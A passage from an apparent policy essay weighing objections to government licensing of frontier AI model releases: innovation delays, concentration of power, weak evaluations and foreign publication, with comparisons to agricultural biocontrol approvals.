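A strict approval rule therefore makes most sense for open-weight releases of the most capable models. The regulator would assess what the model could do after users had removed its safeguards, and would refuse the release if the model then failed a minimum standard. For hosted AI agents, a long review before release would usually give less protection than staged access, compulsory monitoring and a power to suspend the agent.

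### Arguments against a licence

Opponents say that licensing would slow useful work. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the American restrictions threaten innovation, and reports OpenAI's view that government control of access should not become the long-term default. Delays could do considerable harm, since a delayed model might have helped doctors or scientists. But only 12 days passed between GPT-5.6's preview and its clearance, and there are so few frontier developers that a properly staffed regulator should not need a long queue. Delays could still grow, as they did at APHIS, so a licensing law should set deadlines, as New Zealand's does.

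Licensing could also concentrate power in companies that can afford lawyers and assessors. High thresholds would spare most small developers. One federal draft applied only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Such thresholds would not help a well-funded newcomer that wants to publish an open-weight model, but the permanence of the release may justify the burden on that developer.

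The objection that licensing concentrates power in government is harder to answer. The James Madison Institute argues that an official whose approval a company needs to earn revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. The present arrangement is especially open to this abuse because its rules are secret. An AI committee as independent of ministers as New Zealand's, with published standards and access to the courts, would reduce this danger but not remove it. Just Security adds that mandatory licensing would need a basis in statute, so Congress could write these limits into the law.

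A third objection is that the tests are too weak to support a licence, so approval would give false assurance. The tests are weak, but abolishing approval would leave companies relying on them without an outside check. It would be better to let weak evidence justify only a small, reversible release. Developers of open-weight models would find this unsatisfying, because their only reversible option is to host the model before releasing its weights.

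Finally, a developer abroad could publish what an American regulator had refused. The houndstongue weevil reached Montana this way, and RANE expects Chinese companies to gain from American restrictions. A national licence cannot prevent foreign publication, but it can provide some delay while the country's own developers are ahead, as the Center for American Progress believes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly are. The delay does some good if people use it to repair vulnerable software before a foreign model catches up. If the leading developers were only a few weeks ahead, or if nobody used the delay, the licence would hold back domestic companies and protect very few people.
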